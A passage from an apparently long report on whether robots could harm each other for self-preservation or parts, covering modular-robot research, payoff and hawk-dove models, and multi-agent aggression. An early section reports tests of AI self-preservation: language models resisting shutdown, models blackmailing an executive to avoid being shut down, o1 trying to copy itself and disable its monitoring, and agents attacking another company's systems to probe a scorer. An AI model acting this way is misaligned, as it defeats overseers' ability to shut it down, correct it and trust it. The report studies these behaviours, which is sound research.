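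The game explains why a robot might accept a person's decision to shut it down, but a worn motor is not a decision and carries no information about what anyone wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast the off switch with a lightning strike. A robot built this way could therefore still have a reason to replace the motor. But it would also be unsure whether its owner wanted it to ambush and strip another robot, so it would have a reason to ask first.

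Asking a human first helps only if someone is there to answer. In the model, the robot loses nothing by waiting and the human is always available, but the ambush is most plausible in places people seldom visit. The robot also defers to only one person, its owner. If the neighbouring robot belonged to someone else, an owner who didn't care about that person's loss could approve the theft.

### Tests on language models

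Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models show anything like Omohundro's self-protective drive. The models in these tests can run commands or send emails. The results have some bearing on robots that run on foundation models, which use the same kind of software.

Thorstad describes the broadest test, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would start a program to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

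Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the prompt explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, a review of this research, Chin (2026) disagrees with that last figure and puts Grok 4 at about 90% under the strongest instruction. Thorstad's account is easier to believe because he gives a separate rate for each instruction, and Chin's number is close to the one Thorstad reports for no instruction. The accounts agree better on o3. Chin reports that in an earlier Palisade trial, o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply and in 7 of 100 runs with one.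 Claude and Gemini models almost always complied in the same trial.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then tested whether the models had simply misunderstood. Thorstad reports that they took the strengthened request and told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to ask for the next problem. Resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system.

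The second result is hard to reconcile with a fear of deletion, which should have increased resistance. Chin reports that Palisade found the opposite effect, with models resisting more when they learned that they would never run again. The two findings may be compatible, because the DeepMind version also gave the models a reason to comply. Together, they suggest that wording strongly influences the behaviour and that no single motive explains it.

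According to Chin, Palisade suggests that training on maths and coding may teach models to work around obstacles, because it rewards correct final answers. Models would then preserve themselves as a means of finishing a task, without a separate wish to survive. The DeepMind result is compatible with this explanation. Omohundro expected a self-preservation drive to take effect unless something contradicted it, and a clear instruction to shut down does contradict it. The dispute is therefore mostly about how strong the tendency is and how easily people can override it.

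Thorstad thinks the Palisade test provides little support for fears of catastrophe, because it used one kind of task, the resistance hurt nobody, and most of it came from one of the thirteen models. The last point holds only for the runs in which the models were told to comply. Without that instruction, all three of the most capable models resisted. The runs without it may be more relevant to unintended behaviour in robots, because an operator who had never imagined one robot stripping another would not have told either what to do about it.

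Palisade also tested a physical robot in December 2025. Chin says the robot showed some resistance to shutdown, and that instructions to allow shutdown reduced but did not eliminate this resistance. He gives no rates and does not mention a second machine. The trial is evidence that the behaviour can carry over from a computer to a robot, but not that a robot would harm another one.

Some language models harmed others in tests where that was the only way left to protect a goal. In an Anthropic study from June 2025, which Chin summarises, sixteen models from several companies worked in a simulated office with access to its email. In one scenario, a model discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad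 argues that language models understand morality too well to pursue a badly stated goal at any cost. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it had to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused with sensible reasons, but a good answer in conversation does not guarantee good conduct.

The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful options, and they had not seen such behaviour in real use. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced it but did not eliminate it. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test, so a low rate in a test may be misleading. Training helped more than instructions did. In a May 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reported that training on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail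 rate from 65% to 19%, and newer Claude models are at or near zero on the original test. Anthropic has since found other kinds of misconduct in tests of models working on their own, including secret tampering with code.

Apollo Research came closest to testing harm from one machine to another. In its evaluation of OpenAI's o1, published in December 2024, the model was given strong instructions to pursue a goal and then found messages suggesting that a new model would soon replace it. Chin reports that o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of tests. In about 5%, it tried to disable the system monitoring it, and this fell below 1% without the strong instructions. Apollo said these tests measured what the model could do, not what it would normally do. The replacement also directly threatened o1's goal, whereas the donor robot in the ambush is only a source of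 parts.

### Harm without a survival motive

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. On that account, they damaged another company's systems to get this information, and their own survival had little to do with it. Similarly, a robot whose own motor still worked would have a reason to take a newer one from another robot if that would let it deliver more parcels.

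## What taking a component requires and when it pays

A robot with a reason to take a neighbour's motor must still diagnose its own fault, find a donor with a compatible part, overpower it or act before it can respond, detach the part, install it and get its own software to accept it. Robots can now do some of this, but the best demonstrations use machines made of interchangeable modules, often with a person controlling them.

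### Diagnosing the fault

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University showed that a robot could work out how its own body had changed. The robot had four legs and eight motorised joints, and started without a description of its own shape. It made a random movement and recorded the sensor readings. Its software then generated 15 models of the body that could explain the readings, and searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because testing that movement would best separate good models from bad ones. After 16 rounds, the robot used the best model to develop a gait. When it lost the lower part of a leg, it repeated the process, found that the leg was shorter and developed a new gait.

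The Cornell robot compensated for its damage rather than repairing it, and most later work has had the same aim. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) divides this work into self-modelling, which the Cornell robot used, and control adaptation, in which a robot finds movements that work without first modelling its own body. Self-modelling takes more data but can cope with larger changes. A robot that recovers by control adaptation may walk again without having identified the part that failed, in which case it could not determine which part to steal in the ambush.

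*Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra, 2025) describes a program that needs only one cheap motion sensor on the robot's main body. The program represents the legs as a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each segment present and a 0 for each one missing. For a leg with three segments, 1 0 0 means only the segment nearest the body is left. The program simulates the robot walking with many possible patterns of damage, and compares the tilting and turning in each simulation with what the sensor recorded. It keeps the better half of the candidates, replaces the rest with mixtures and random alterations, and repeats. On a six-legged robot, this identifies the damaged legs in less than ten minutes, and it worked on data from slopes, sand and rocky ground.

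This method would not find a worn motor, because Farghdani and colleagues count only broken or missing limbs as damage and exclude hardware failures and faulty sensors. A leg with a weak motor still has all its segments, so the correct list would be all ones. They also mention a simpler check, in which the robot's computer signals each motor and looks for a reply. This detects only lost connections, and a weak motor would probably still reply. They cite fault detection from sound or vibration, which comes closer to what the warehouse robot would need.

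Robots that model themselves from camera images also depend on the quality of those images. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur and image noise worsened both the robot's model of its own shape and its recovery from damage. They restored nearly normal performance by cleaning up the images and separating the robot from cluttered backgrounds, which a robot would also face in a warehouse aisle.

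### Finding a donor and overpowering it

Two robots of the same model have compatible motors, but a robot taking one needs it to be in better condition than its own. It diagnoses itself using internal readings, which it doesn't have for a neighbour. It could watch how well the neighbour moves, or check the fleet's maintenance records if it had access. Diagnosis from outside usually needs additional sensors or cameras, which Farghdani and colleagues say can be too expensive or impractical in the field.

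Parts are almost automatically compatible when robots consist of identical modules. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built such a module, the Truss Link, at Columbia University (*Robot metabolism*, 2025). It is a 280-gram bar that extends from 28 to 43 centimetres, with a magnet at each end that can grip other links from many angles. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. Three can form a triangle that steers, and six can form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, which moves by toppling over.

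Wyder and colleagues define robot metabolism by two conditions. The robot must grow by its own abilities, with physical help only from robots made of the same components. Apart from energy, it may take in only robots or robot parts. This definition does not distinguish a loose part from one that another robot is using, so ambushing another robot and taking its parts could qualify.

Truss Link robots would be very bad at taking a component from another robot. The fastest shape that Wyder and colleagues tested, a tetrahedron with a seventh link as a walking stick, moved downhill at about 3 millimetres per second. An operator controlled the links from a keyboard in all the physical experiments, and the researchers discuss adding cameras and motion sensors, among other things, to future versions. Two connected links separate under a pull of about 13.7 newtons, roughly the weight of five links.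 A tetrahedron has six links, so another robot could not carry it off by a single magnetic connection.

Northwestern University's legged metamachines are much more athletic. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes a module made of two 24-centimetre rods joined by a sphere, which contains a motor, a battery and a computer. One module can roll at 0.46 metres per second and jump 37 centimetres. Several modules together can walk across grass, sand, mud and tree roots. But the control policy uses only internal sensors, so the robot cannot see the terrain or a donor.

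Neither team tested a robot against a machine that was trying to get away. An inert donor would be much easier to handle. Farghdani and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearby robots carried a disabled robot to a designated area, so robots can at least move a machine that doesn't resist.

### Detaching the part and installing it

Wyder and colleagues also had a robot replace one of its own parts. Each Truss Link is programmed to detach when its battery falls below a critical level. The link contracts completely, which pulls the magnets back inside their shells and releases the connections. The researchers triggered this sequence in the walking stick of a seven-link robot to see whether the robot could lose the stick and pick up another.

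The robot first attached itself to a loose link nearby. At 36 seconds the walking stick began to contract, and two seconds later it had detached and was rolling down the slope. The robot then toppled forwards and to the right to get into position. It picked up the new link at 192 seconds, swung it into place and was walking with it by 379 seconds. The robot needed the slope to pick up the new link.

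This is the closest demonstration to the theft in the ambush, but the replacement was a loose link that belonged to no other robot. The experiments in which one robot consumed another don't demonstrate such a theft either. In one, a triangle absorbed a three-pointed star, and the six links then folded into a tetrahedron. One operator controlled both robots, and although the star stopped existing as a separate robot, all six links kept working in the new body.

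Even with a human operator, these manoeuvres often failed. Wyder and colleagues tried 37 times to fold the six links into a tetrahedron while they adjusted the surroundings and the operator learned the controls. After the last adjustment, they first succeeded on the sixth attempt. In another experiment, a robot on a raised platform reached down through a slot and lifted a flat arrangement of links until it could close into a tetrahedron. The team needed 61 trials to find a suitable setup, which produced a tetrahedron in three of ten attempts. They also ran 2,000 simulations of links moving at random for up to 20 minutes. The flat six-link shape appeared in 44.3% of these and the tetrahedron in none, so a robot would be unlikely to discover the harder manoeuvres by chance.

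A robot needs no tools to separate modules joined by magnets. In a metamachine, six machine screws with nuts hold each connection between modules, and the connection withstands a pull of 3.5 kilonewtons, more than 250 times the force that separates two Truss Links. A robot taking a module would need a screwdriver and a hand to hold it. To take only the motor, it would also have to open the sphere, where the motor shares a mounting with the battery and circuit board.

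Yu and colleagues write that their metamachines "cannot yet autonomously absorb additional modules" or repair themselves by rearranging their parts. Lone modules can roll home, but Yu and colleagues expect them to deliver themselves to "the human or robot that assembles them". Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026) makes this sound easier, reporting that a leg that breaks off can "roll home and rejoin its team". The article appeared later than the paper but does not describe a new connector, so "rejoin" probably means that somebody bolts the leg back on.

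A robot with hands would also have to tell its own limbs from the donor's at close quarters. This looks solvable. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, describes a humanoid that can pick out its own body among several by sending a motion command and identifying which one moves.

### Getting the software to accept the part

A new part can also make the controller's model of the robot's body inaccurate. According to the same survey, a program that rewrites itself only has to keep track of its code, while a humanoid must also update its model of its body. This problem is small if the stolen motor is identical to the old one, because the robot's shape stays the same and the controller may need only recalibration.

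Stealing a whole limb would be harder. Yu and colleagues trained a separate control policy in simulation for each body design, with a single policy controlling all the modules in a robot. In their experiments, that policy ran on a remote computer connected by Wi-Fi. A four-legged robot that attached a stolen fifth leg would still have a policy trained for four, and the new leg might still be taking commands from the donor's controller. A manufacturer could also program its robots to reject unrecognised parts.

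A robot can adapt to losing a leg more easily than to gaining one. Yu and colleagues trained another policy for a five-module robot, using examples of successful walking from many damaged versions of it. With this policy, the robot kept moving in damage scenarios it had not been trained on, and when undamaged it was as fast as with the original policy. A robot that can keep moving after damage has less need to take parts from other machines.

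### Sharing parts without removing them

Robots can sometimes use a neighbour's components without removing them. EPFL's *Resource-sharing boosts robotic resilience* reports how engineers at the Swiss university did this with Mori3, a robot made of four triangular modules that fold against each other. They cut off the central module's battery power, wireless communication and sensing. A dead module in that position would normally block the other three modules, but its neighbours supplied the missing power, communication and sensing through their connections. The robot walked to a barrier and bent to pass under it.

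The work addresses a general weakness of modular robots, which is that more modules mean more things that can break. *Memento Mori*, another EPFL study, describes their failures as having "the frequency of a distributed system but the severity of a centralised system". Suppose each module has a 10% chance of losing its battery and a 10% chance of losing its radio, and that the robot needs all of them. The chance that everything works is 0.9⁸, or 43%, with four modules and 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, with eight. If the modules can share batteries but not radios, the battery risk almost disappears, but the chance that all the radios work still falls from 66% with four modules to 43% with eight. In their own analysis, EPFL's engineers likewise found that reliability increased with the number of modules only when the modules shared all their power, communication and sensing.

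The donor loses some energy by sharing but keeps working. Sharing would not help the warehouse robot much, because motors are not among the shared resources. It would help a robot with a dead battery, and EPFL suggests that members of a swarm could one day dock with each other to exchange energy and information.

None of this work has produced a robot that could carry out the ambush, but the separate abilities are improving, and some engineers want robots to use one another's parts. In Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, Hod Lipson, a co-author of the Truss Link work, argues that people won't be able to maintain all the machines they come to depend on, so robots will have to take care of themselves. Wyder expects the first uses to be in disaster recovery and space exploration, where a broken robot may have to wait a long time for a technician.

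### When a theft would pay

If a robot could do everything the theft requires, whether it should try would depend on what it stands to gain and lose. The small model below illustrates this with made-up numbers.

The robot earns 1 point in every step in which it works. Its failure probability, p, is the chance that it stops working permanently in a given step. As before, the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The robot's value V is the total it can expect to earn:

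V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V

The 1 is what it earns now. With probability 1 − p it is still working at the next step, where it has the same prospects as before, discounted by γ. Solving for V gives

V = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Let γ be 0.99. With a failing motor and p = 0.10, V is 1/0.109, or 9.17. With a good motor and p = 0.01, V is 1/0.0199, or 50.25.

Now let the robot try to steal a good motor, with probability q of success. If it succeeds, its value rises to 50.25. If it fails, the attempt destroys it and its value is 0. Theft pays when

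q × 50.25 > 9.17

so q must be above 18%. An attempt with a 20% chance of success is worth 10.05 and therefore pays, although it would destroy the robot four times out of five. The robot takes such a bad bet because it is about to break down anyway and has little to lose.

Suppose instead that a legitimate spare will arrive in five steps and the robot keeps working in the meantime. It can expect to earn 4.02 points while it waits. If it survives to receive the spare, it will then be worth 50.25 points. Its chance of surviving all five steps is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which discounting reduces to a weight of 0.56, so this future value is worth 28.22 points now. Waiting is therefore worth 4.02 + 28.22 = 32.24 points, and theft is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 64%.

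Most of the danger in waiting comes from continuing to run on a bad motor, so the robot would do better still to stop work until the spare arrived, provided that it could not break down while idle. Waiting would then be worth 0.99⁵ × 50.25 = 47.79, even though the robot would earn nothing for five steps, and theft would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 95%.

The robot also gains less from stealing a motor if it gives little weight to future reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, a point earned ten steps from now counts for less than a thousandth of a point earned now. The failing robot's expected return is then 1.82 and a healthy robot's is 1.98, so a new motor adds only 0.16. Even if no spare is on the way, stealing a motor raises the robot's expected return only if the chance of success is above 92%.

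The 18% figure assumes that the theft takes no time, but in an ambush the robot has to wait for a donor to come past. If it waits ten steps, earning nothing and still running a 10% risk of breakdown in each, a successful theft is worth only 15.85 when the wait begins, and the threshold rises to 58%. If it waits 15 steps or more, even a theft that is certain to succeed isn't worth it.

| Situation | Value without theft | Value of a theft certain to succeed | Theft pays above |
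|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, no spare coming | 9.17 | 50.25 | 18% |
| Same, but the theft takes ten steps | 9.17 | 15.85 | 58% |
| γ = 0.99, spare in five steps, robot keeps working | 32.24 | 50.25 | 64% |
| γ = 0.99, spare in five steps, robot stops safely | 47.79 | 50.25 | 95% |
| γ = 0.5, no spare coming | 1.82 | 1.98 | 92% |

All these thresholds hold only if a failed theft destroys the thief. If the thief could give up and drive away unharmed, it would lose nothing by trying. When no spare was coming, an instant theft would then be worth attempting at any chance of success.

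### Counting the whole fleet

The calculation so far leaves out the donor, which a fleet objective would include because it counts the performance of all the robots in a group. With γ = 0.99, a healthy robot and a failing one are together worth 59.43, using unrounded values. If the failing robot takes the part it needs from the healthy one, its own value rises by 41.08 to 50.25, but the donor's falls to zero and the fleet loses 9.17. The fleet would lose the same amount by scrapping the failing robot, since either way it would have one healthy robot left.

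If a theft fails and the donor is undamaged, the thief is worth nothing and the donor 50.25, so the fleet's total is the same as after a successful theft. Trying therefore lowers that total by 9.17 whatever the chance of success, and a robot that followed the fleet objective would never attempt a theft.

Two failing robots give the opposite result. Left as they are, they are worth 18.35 in total. If one has a bad motor and the other a bad battery, an owner can combine their good parts into one healthy robot worth 50.25. This authorised cannibalisation nearly triples the value of the fleet. It works only if the faults are different, because two robots with bad motors can't supply a good one.

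A robot whose objective counts only its own points gains 41.08 points by taking a good motor, whether the donor is healthy or about to stop working for some other reason. The objective would have to include the donor's loss to distinguish a wasteful theft from a sensible repair.

However, a fleet objective doesn't protect every donor. Stripping a donor raises the fleet's total whenever the donor's own value is below 41.08, which in this model means a failure probability above about 1.4% per step. A robot with a 2% failure probability would work for another 50 steps on average, but its value is only 33.56. Stripping it to repair a robot with a failing motor would raise the total, if the repaired robot was as reliable as a healthy one. A fleet objective could therefore also lead a robot to strip a working neighbour, and if nobody had authorised that, it might surprise the owner as much as a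 selfish theft would.

### What the model leaves out

The robot in the model has exact values for its failure probability and its chance of success, which a real robot would have to estimate. Vibration can reveal wear in a motor's bearings, but a robot could not determine from a sign of wear alone how likely the motor is to fail in the next step. A robot that wrongly concluded its motor was failing could needlessly destroy itself and a neighbour. The model also assumes that a stolen motor is as good as any healthy one and that installing it always works.

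Breakdown is permanent in the model. In a warehouse, a technician would eventually restart a stalled robot, so a failing robot would be worth more than 9.17 and would have less reason to take the risk. The 18% threshold fits a remote site with no repair service much better than a warehouse.

The model also assumes that nobody reacts to the theft. Operators who noticed it would probably switch the thief off, which would reduce what it gained. Other robots might use the same decision rule, which would make the thief a target because of its new motor. If thieves raised a healthy robot's failure probability from 1% to 5%, that robot would be worth 16.81 instead of 50.25, and theft would be worthwhile only above 55%. The model omits competition for a loose spare and any penalty for damaging other machines, and either could change the result.

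The fleet totals count a full point per step for every working robot. If there are only enough parcels for one robot, a second adds nothing, and the fleet loses only a reserve when it is stripped. The totals also don't account for who owns the robots. If one owner's failing robot strips another's healthy one, the first owner gains 41.08 and the second loses 50.25, so the first has little reason to adopt an objective that counts both.

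A trained robot does not have to calculate any of these values. The thresholds describe what a perfect maximiser would do, and an imperfect policy could miss a worthwhile theft or attempt one that has no chance of succeeding.

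## Competition between robots for energy and parts

If a stockroom has two spare motors, two failing robots can both be repaired. If it has only one, the same maintenance routine sends both robots to the same shelf, and the one that arrives second stays broken. What each robot does to keep itself running now stops the other from doing the same, even though neither program has changed. A robot that can block, shove or disable the other may then score better by doing so.

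The payoff model in the previous section compared theft with waiting and left out contests of this kind. Biologists have studied such contests for decades, because animals also compete for food and territory that only one of them can have.

### Two robots and one spare

The standard model is the hawk-dove game, which *The effects of herding and dispersal behaviour on the evolution of cooperation* credits to Maynard Smith and Price. They wanted to explain why animals such as red deer only occasionally settle contests with violence.

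Suppose that two robots meet at a loose spare. The spare is worth B to whichever robot gets it, and losing a fight costs C. Each robot either fights (the hawk) or gives way (the dove). If both fight, each has an even chance of winning. If both give way, each has an even chance of ending up with the spare. The first robot's average gain is then:

| First robot | Second robot fights | Second robot gives way |
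|---|---|---|
| Fights | (B − C)/2 | B |
| Gives way | 0 | B/2 |

Now let x be the share of robots in the population that fight. A robot that fights can expect

x(B − C)/2 + (1 − x)B

and a robot that gives way can expect

(1 − x)B/2

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(B − xC)/2

Fighting is the better strategy when this difference is positive, which is when x is below B/C. A fighter then meets enough robots that give way to make fighting worthwhile. When x is above B/C, fighters injure one another so often that giving way is better. The population is therefore stable when the share of fighters is B/C. If B is greater than C, the difference is positive even when every robot fights, so they all fight.

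Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, call a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can do better once the whole population has adopted it. They conclude that contests between equals are likely to settle on a stable mixture of fighting and not fighting. Among robots, some could always fight and others never, or identical robots could each fight with probability B/C. Either outcome requires some process that leads robots to adopt strategies that score better. Engineers might copy the more successful controllers, or the robots might learn from their own results.

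Under the payoff model, B is the value that a good motor adds to a robot. If losing a fight destroys the robot, C is the robot's entire value before the fight.

| Failure probability p | C (value before the fight) | B (gain from the spare) | Stable share of fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.015 | 40.24 | 10.01 | 25% |
| 0.02 | 33.56 | 16.69 | 50% |
| 0.03 | 25.19 | 25.06 | 99% |
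| 0.05 | 16.81 | 33.44 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 9.17 | 41.08 | 100% |

Each additional percentage point of failure probability raises the share of robots that fight by about 50 percentage points, and all of them fight once the probability is just above 3%. At 2%, half of the robots would fight for a new motor, although few operators would regard a robot with that failure probability as an emergency.

At p = 0.02, both robots fight in about a quarter of meetings, and each of those fights destroys one of them. At p = 0.10, this happens in every meeting. Each failing robot can expect to gain (41.08 − 9.17)/2 = 15.95 from the fight. Both would do better if both gave way, since each could then expect 41.08/2 = 20.54. But fighting has a higher expected gain than giving way whatever the other robot does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

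More robots make it worse. *The effects of herding* extends the game to larger groups in which one fighter wins and all the others pay the cost. With n fighters, each can expect

(B − (n − 1)C)/n

For robots with p = 0.10, this stays above zero for up to five fighters, so a failing robot still does better by joining a fight against four others than by staying out. One spare motor would then repair one robot, and the fleet would lose the other four.

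### Machines with little to lose

As a motor wears out, the robot gains more from a replacement and loses less in a failed fight. Biologists have described both effects in animals. *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* points out that a hungry animal may value the same food more than a well-fed one and so fight longer or harder for it. *Game theory in biology*, a review of fifty years of game-theory models, covers animals with little future to protect. If the loser of a contest will never reproduce, a weaker animal has no reason to withdraw, and the models predict a fight to the death. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight this way, even though they are probably related, because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps injure one another more severely in species where fewer females emerge in each fig.

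The game assumes even odds, which overstates a failing robot's chance of winning, since it would probably be the weaker fighter. Fighting can still be worthwhile at lower odds. Against an opponent that is certain to fight, it is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above C/(B + C). That threshold is 18% for a robot with p = 0.10, the same figure as for an instant theft, and 67% for a robot with p = 0.02.

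If these two robots meet at the same spare part and each can tell the other's condition, the failing robot should fight and the healthier one should give way. With even odds of winning, the healthier robot would lose 8.43 points on average by fighting, so the failing robot gets the part without a fight. This is also better for the fleet, which gains 41.08 points from repairing the failing robot and only 16.69 from repairing the other. The danger comes when robots misjudge each other's condition or when several are failing at once.

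Animals often avoid fights by following a convention, such as letting whoever arrived first keep the territory. Robots could use the same convention to decide which of them gets a spare motor. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argued that such conventions have a limit. When winning contests is the main way to reproduce, natural selection won't favour obeying a convention in individuals that always lose under it. He called this the desperado effect. Giving the spare to the first robot to arrive works fairly well if every robot is sometimes first. But a robot with a bad motor is slow and would nearly always arrive second, so it would gain almost nothing by following the rule. Engineers can write the rule into the software so that robots follow it even if they keep losing, but robots left to learn which rules are worth following could learn to ignore it.

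The game is about a loose spare, but in the ambush the motor is still running inside another robot. A robot that lets another take a loose spare keeps whatever it already had, while a donor that gives up its motor loses everything. It cannot lose more by resisting, so any donor that protects itself should resist, whatever its condition.

Whether robots fight depends more on the shortage of spares than on wear. Suppose a robot with p = 0.10 can plan on receiving another spare in five steps if it gives way now. If it keeps working in the meantime, waiting is worth 32.24 points and the contested spare adds only 18.01, so the stable share of fighters falls from 100% to 56%. If it can switch itself off safely until the delivery, waiting is worth 47.79 points, the contested spare adds 2.46, and the share falls to about 5%, although the motor is equally worn in all three cases.

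### Pushing and crowding at a charger

Robots have competed for energy in a laboratory. In the mid-1990s, Luc Steels of the University of Brussels and the Oxford animal behaviour researcher David McFarland revived a 1949 experiment in which Grey Walter built two electronic "tortoises" that drove to a hutch to recharge. Steels described the new version in the magazine Cabinet. His robots also followed a light to a charging station, but lamps in boxes around the arena drained the station's supply. A robot could put out a lamp by pushing against its box, which left more energy for charging, but the lamp came on again after a while. Steels set the drain so high that a robot on its own would run out of energy and "die".

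With two robots, a cycle developed. One charged while the other pushed the boxes. When the working robot ran low on energy, it drove to the station, pushed the other one out and took its place. This is much like the two vacuum cleaners at the beginning of this report, except that the displaced robot then pushed the boxes, which helped make energy available for the next charge.

Each robot also adjusted how hard it worked. If it found too little energy at the station, it worked harder next time, and if there was energy left over, it worked less. For a while the two robots shared the work about equally and did nearly as well as the environment allowed. Then one began working half as much as the other, which soon nearly ran out of energy.

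Both robots had the same hardware and software, and Steels traces the difference to chance. If the first robot happens to hit the boxes less often in one round, the second finds less energy when it charges, so it works harder. The first then finds more energy and works less, which leaves the second with even less. Small chance differences grow in this way until the unequal arrangement becomes stable.

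Steels had designed the robots to keep themselves running. They went to charge when they were low, and their only adjustment rule depended on how much energy they found. He says that nobody programmed the timing of the cycle or the exploitation, but he doesn't say whether the pushing had its own rule or resulted from driving towards the light. The pushing did little harm, since the robots needed to take turns. The adjustment rule did more serious harm because it nearly shut one robot down without any attack, which an engineer looking only for collisions would have missed.

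Geere's *When you teach robots to be 'ethical', they turn into penguins* describes a simulation by Chris Headleand of Bangor University in which very simply programmed agents had to reach a power source before they ran out of energy and "died". The agents packed together around the source. Those close to it stayed calm, while those at the edge swerved about and kept trying to get in. Some appeared to sacrifice themselves to save others, though Headleand said only that they could look ethical to an observer.

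Survival was part of the task here too, but Geere mentions no attacks and doesn't say whether the agents could attack. He also gives no numbers, so his article is weak evidence. It does illustrate that an agent can deprive others of energy just by staying where it is. A robot that parks on the only charger and is slow to leave could have the same effect.

### Learning to disable a rival

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a DeepMind experiment that trained pairs of agents in a game called Gathering. An agent earned one point for each apple it collected, and the apple grew back after a set time. Each agent could also fire a beam straight ahead. Agents could not die, but two hits removed one from the game for a set period. Nobody told the agents to attack, and hitting a rival earned no points. The only possible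 benefit was some time alone with the apples.

The agents learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often agents fired while both agents were in play. Agents fired more often if they had trained where apples grew back slowly than if they had trained where apples were plentiful. When firing changed during training, it almost always increased.

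Agents in Gathering also became more aggressive when a hit removed the rival for longer. In the hawk-dove game, fights become rarer as losing becomes more harmful. Gathering differs because the winner benefits from the loser's absence, so a longer removal increases the benefit of winning as well as the harm of losing. The ambush is similar because taking the motor both disables the donor and repairs the attacker.

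Leibo and colleagues classified this conflict by matching aggressive agents with peaceful ones and averaging their scores. Most of the games that posed a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, like the meeting between two failing robots. An agent scored higher by attacking its rival than by leaving it alone, even if the rival was aggressive, because two aggressive agents took turns removing each other and each got some time alone.

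Three changes to the agents themselves made a difference:

- A higher discount factor made agents fire more. Hitting a rival takes time and pays off only afterwards. In the payoff model, too, a robot that gave little weight to later points had little reason to steal. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even the patient agents didn't learn to attack.
- A larger neural network also increased firing. Aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than walking to an apple.
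- A larger store of past experience to learn from reduced firing, probably because it helped agents to dodge more than it helped them to aim.

Agents with larger networks cooperated more in Leibo and colleagues' other game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves earned more by catching prey together. Cooperation was the harder skill there, and greater capacity helped the agents learn whichever profitable behaviour was more difficult. More capable robots would therefore not necessarily be more violent. But stripping a motor from a resisting robot is difficult, so on this reasoning a simple learner would be less likely than a more capable one to acquire the habit.

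The agents in Gathering learned to disable each other when apples were scarce, even though their survival was neither at stake nor rewarded. Competition for apples was therefore enough to produce aggression without a drive for self-preservation. A reward for staying in operation could make agents more aggressive, but Leibo and colleagues didn't test one.

### Guarding a source of food

In *Pros and cons of sociality across ecological niches* (September 2026), Miletitch, Cambier and colleagues built aggression into simulated robots to test when it was beneficial. They were interested in the origins of human language. The simulation had 50 small wheeled robots in two nests of 25, with two sources of food between the nests. The robots searched for items and carried them home. They had no energy level and couldn't die, and the number of items collected served as a proxy for survival.

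When robots met, one could offer a word to the other. The receiver accepted with a probability that Miletitch and colleagues call its sociality. If it refused, it "attacked", which only sent the first robot back to its nest. Friendly robots started with a sociality of 0.9 and aggressive ones with 0.1. The robots could not tell which nest another came from, but each remembered its last ten exchanges with every other robot. An exchange succeeded if the receiver already knew the word.

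A robot's sociality towards another robot was the average over those ten exchanges, with the starting value filling any empty places. After one success, an aggressive robot's sociality towards its partner rose from 0.1 to (1 + 9 × 0.1)/10 = 0.19. After one failure instead, it fell to 0.09. Robots from the same nest met more often than robots from different nests, and they came to share a word and become friendly to each other much sooner.

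Miletitch and colleagues ran each set-up 100 times for 10,000 simulated seconds. They varied how fast food reappeared and whether it lay at two points, in clusters or all over the arena. When the robots from both nests had the same temperament, friendly robots collected more food than aggressive ones, mainly where food was abundant. Aggressive robots kept sending each other home before they had explored far.

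When a friendly nest faced an aggressive one, the friendly robots generally collected more at first. The aggressive robots then became less aggressive towards each other. Once their average sociality towards nestmates passed 0.9, they could explore as freely as the friendly robots while still driving outsiders away. From then on, the aggressive nest had a territory to itself. This advantage was clearest when food was scarce and lay at only two points, which made it easy to guard.

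For robots that compete for parts, the most worrying result is that cooperation within the aggressive nest made it more effective against the other nest. A warehouse owner might be pleased that their robots had stopped obstructing each other, while a second owner's robots in the same building could no longer reach the chargers. A single stockroom or charging bay is also like food at a single point.

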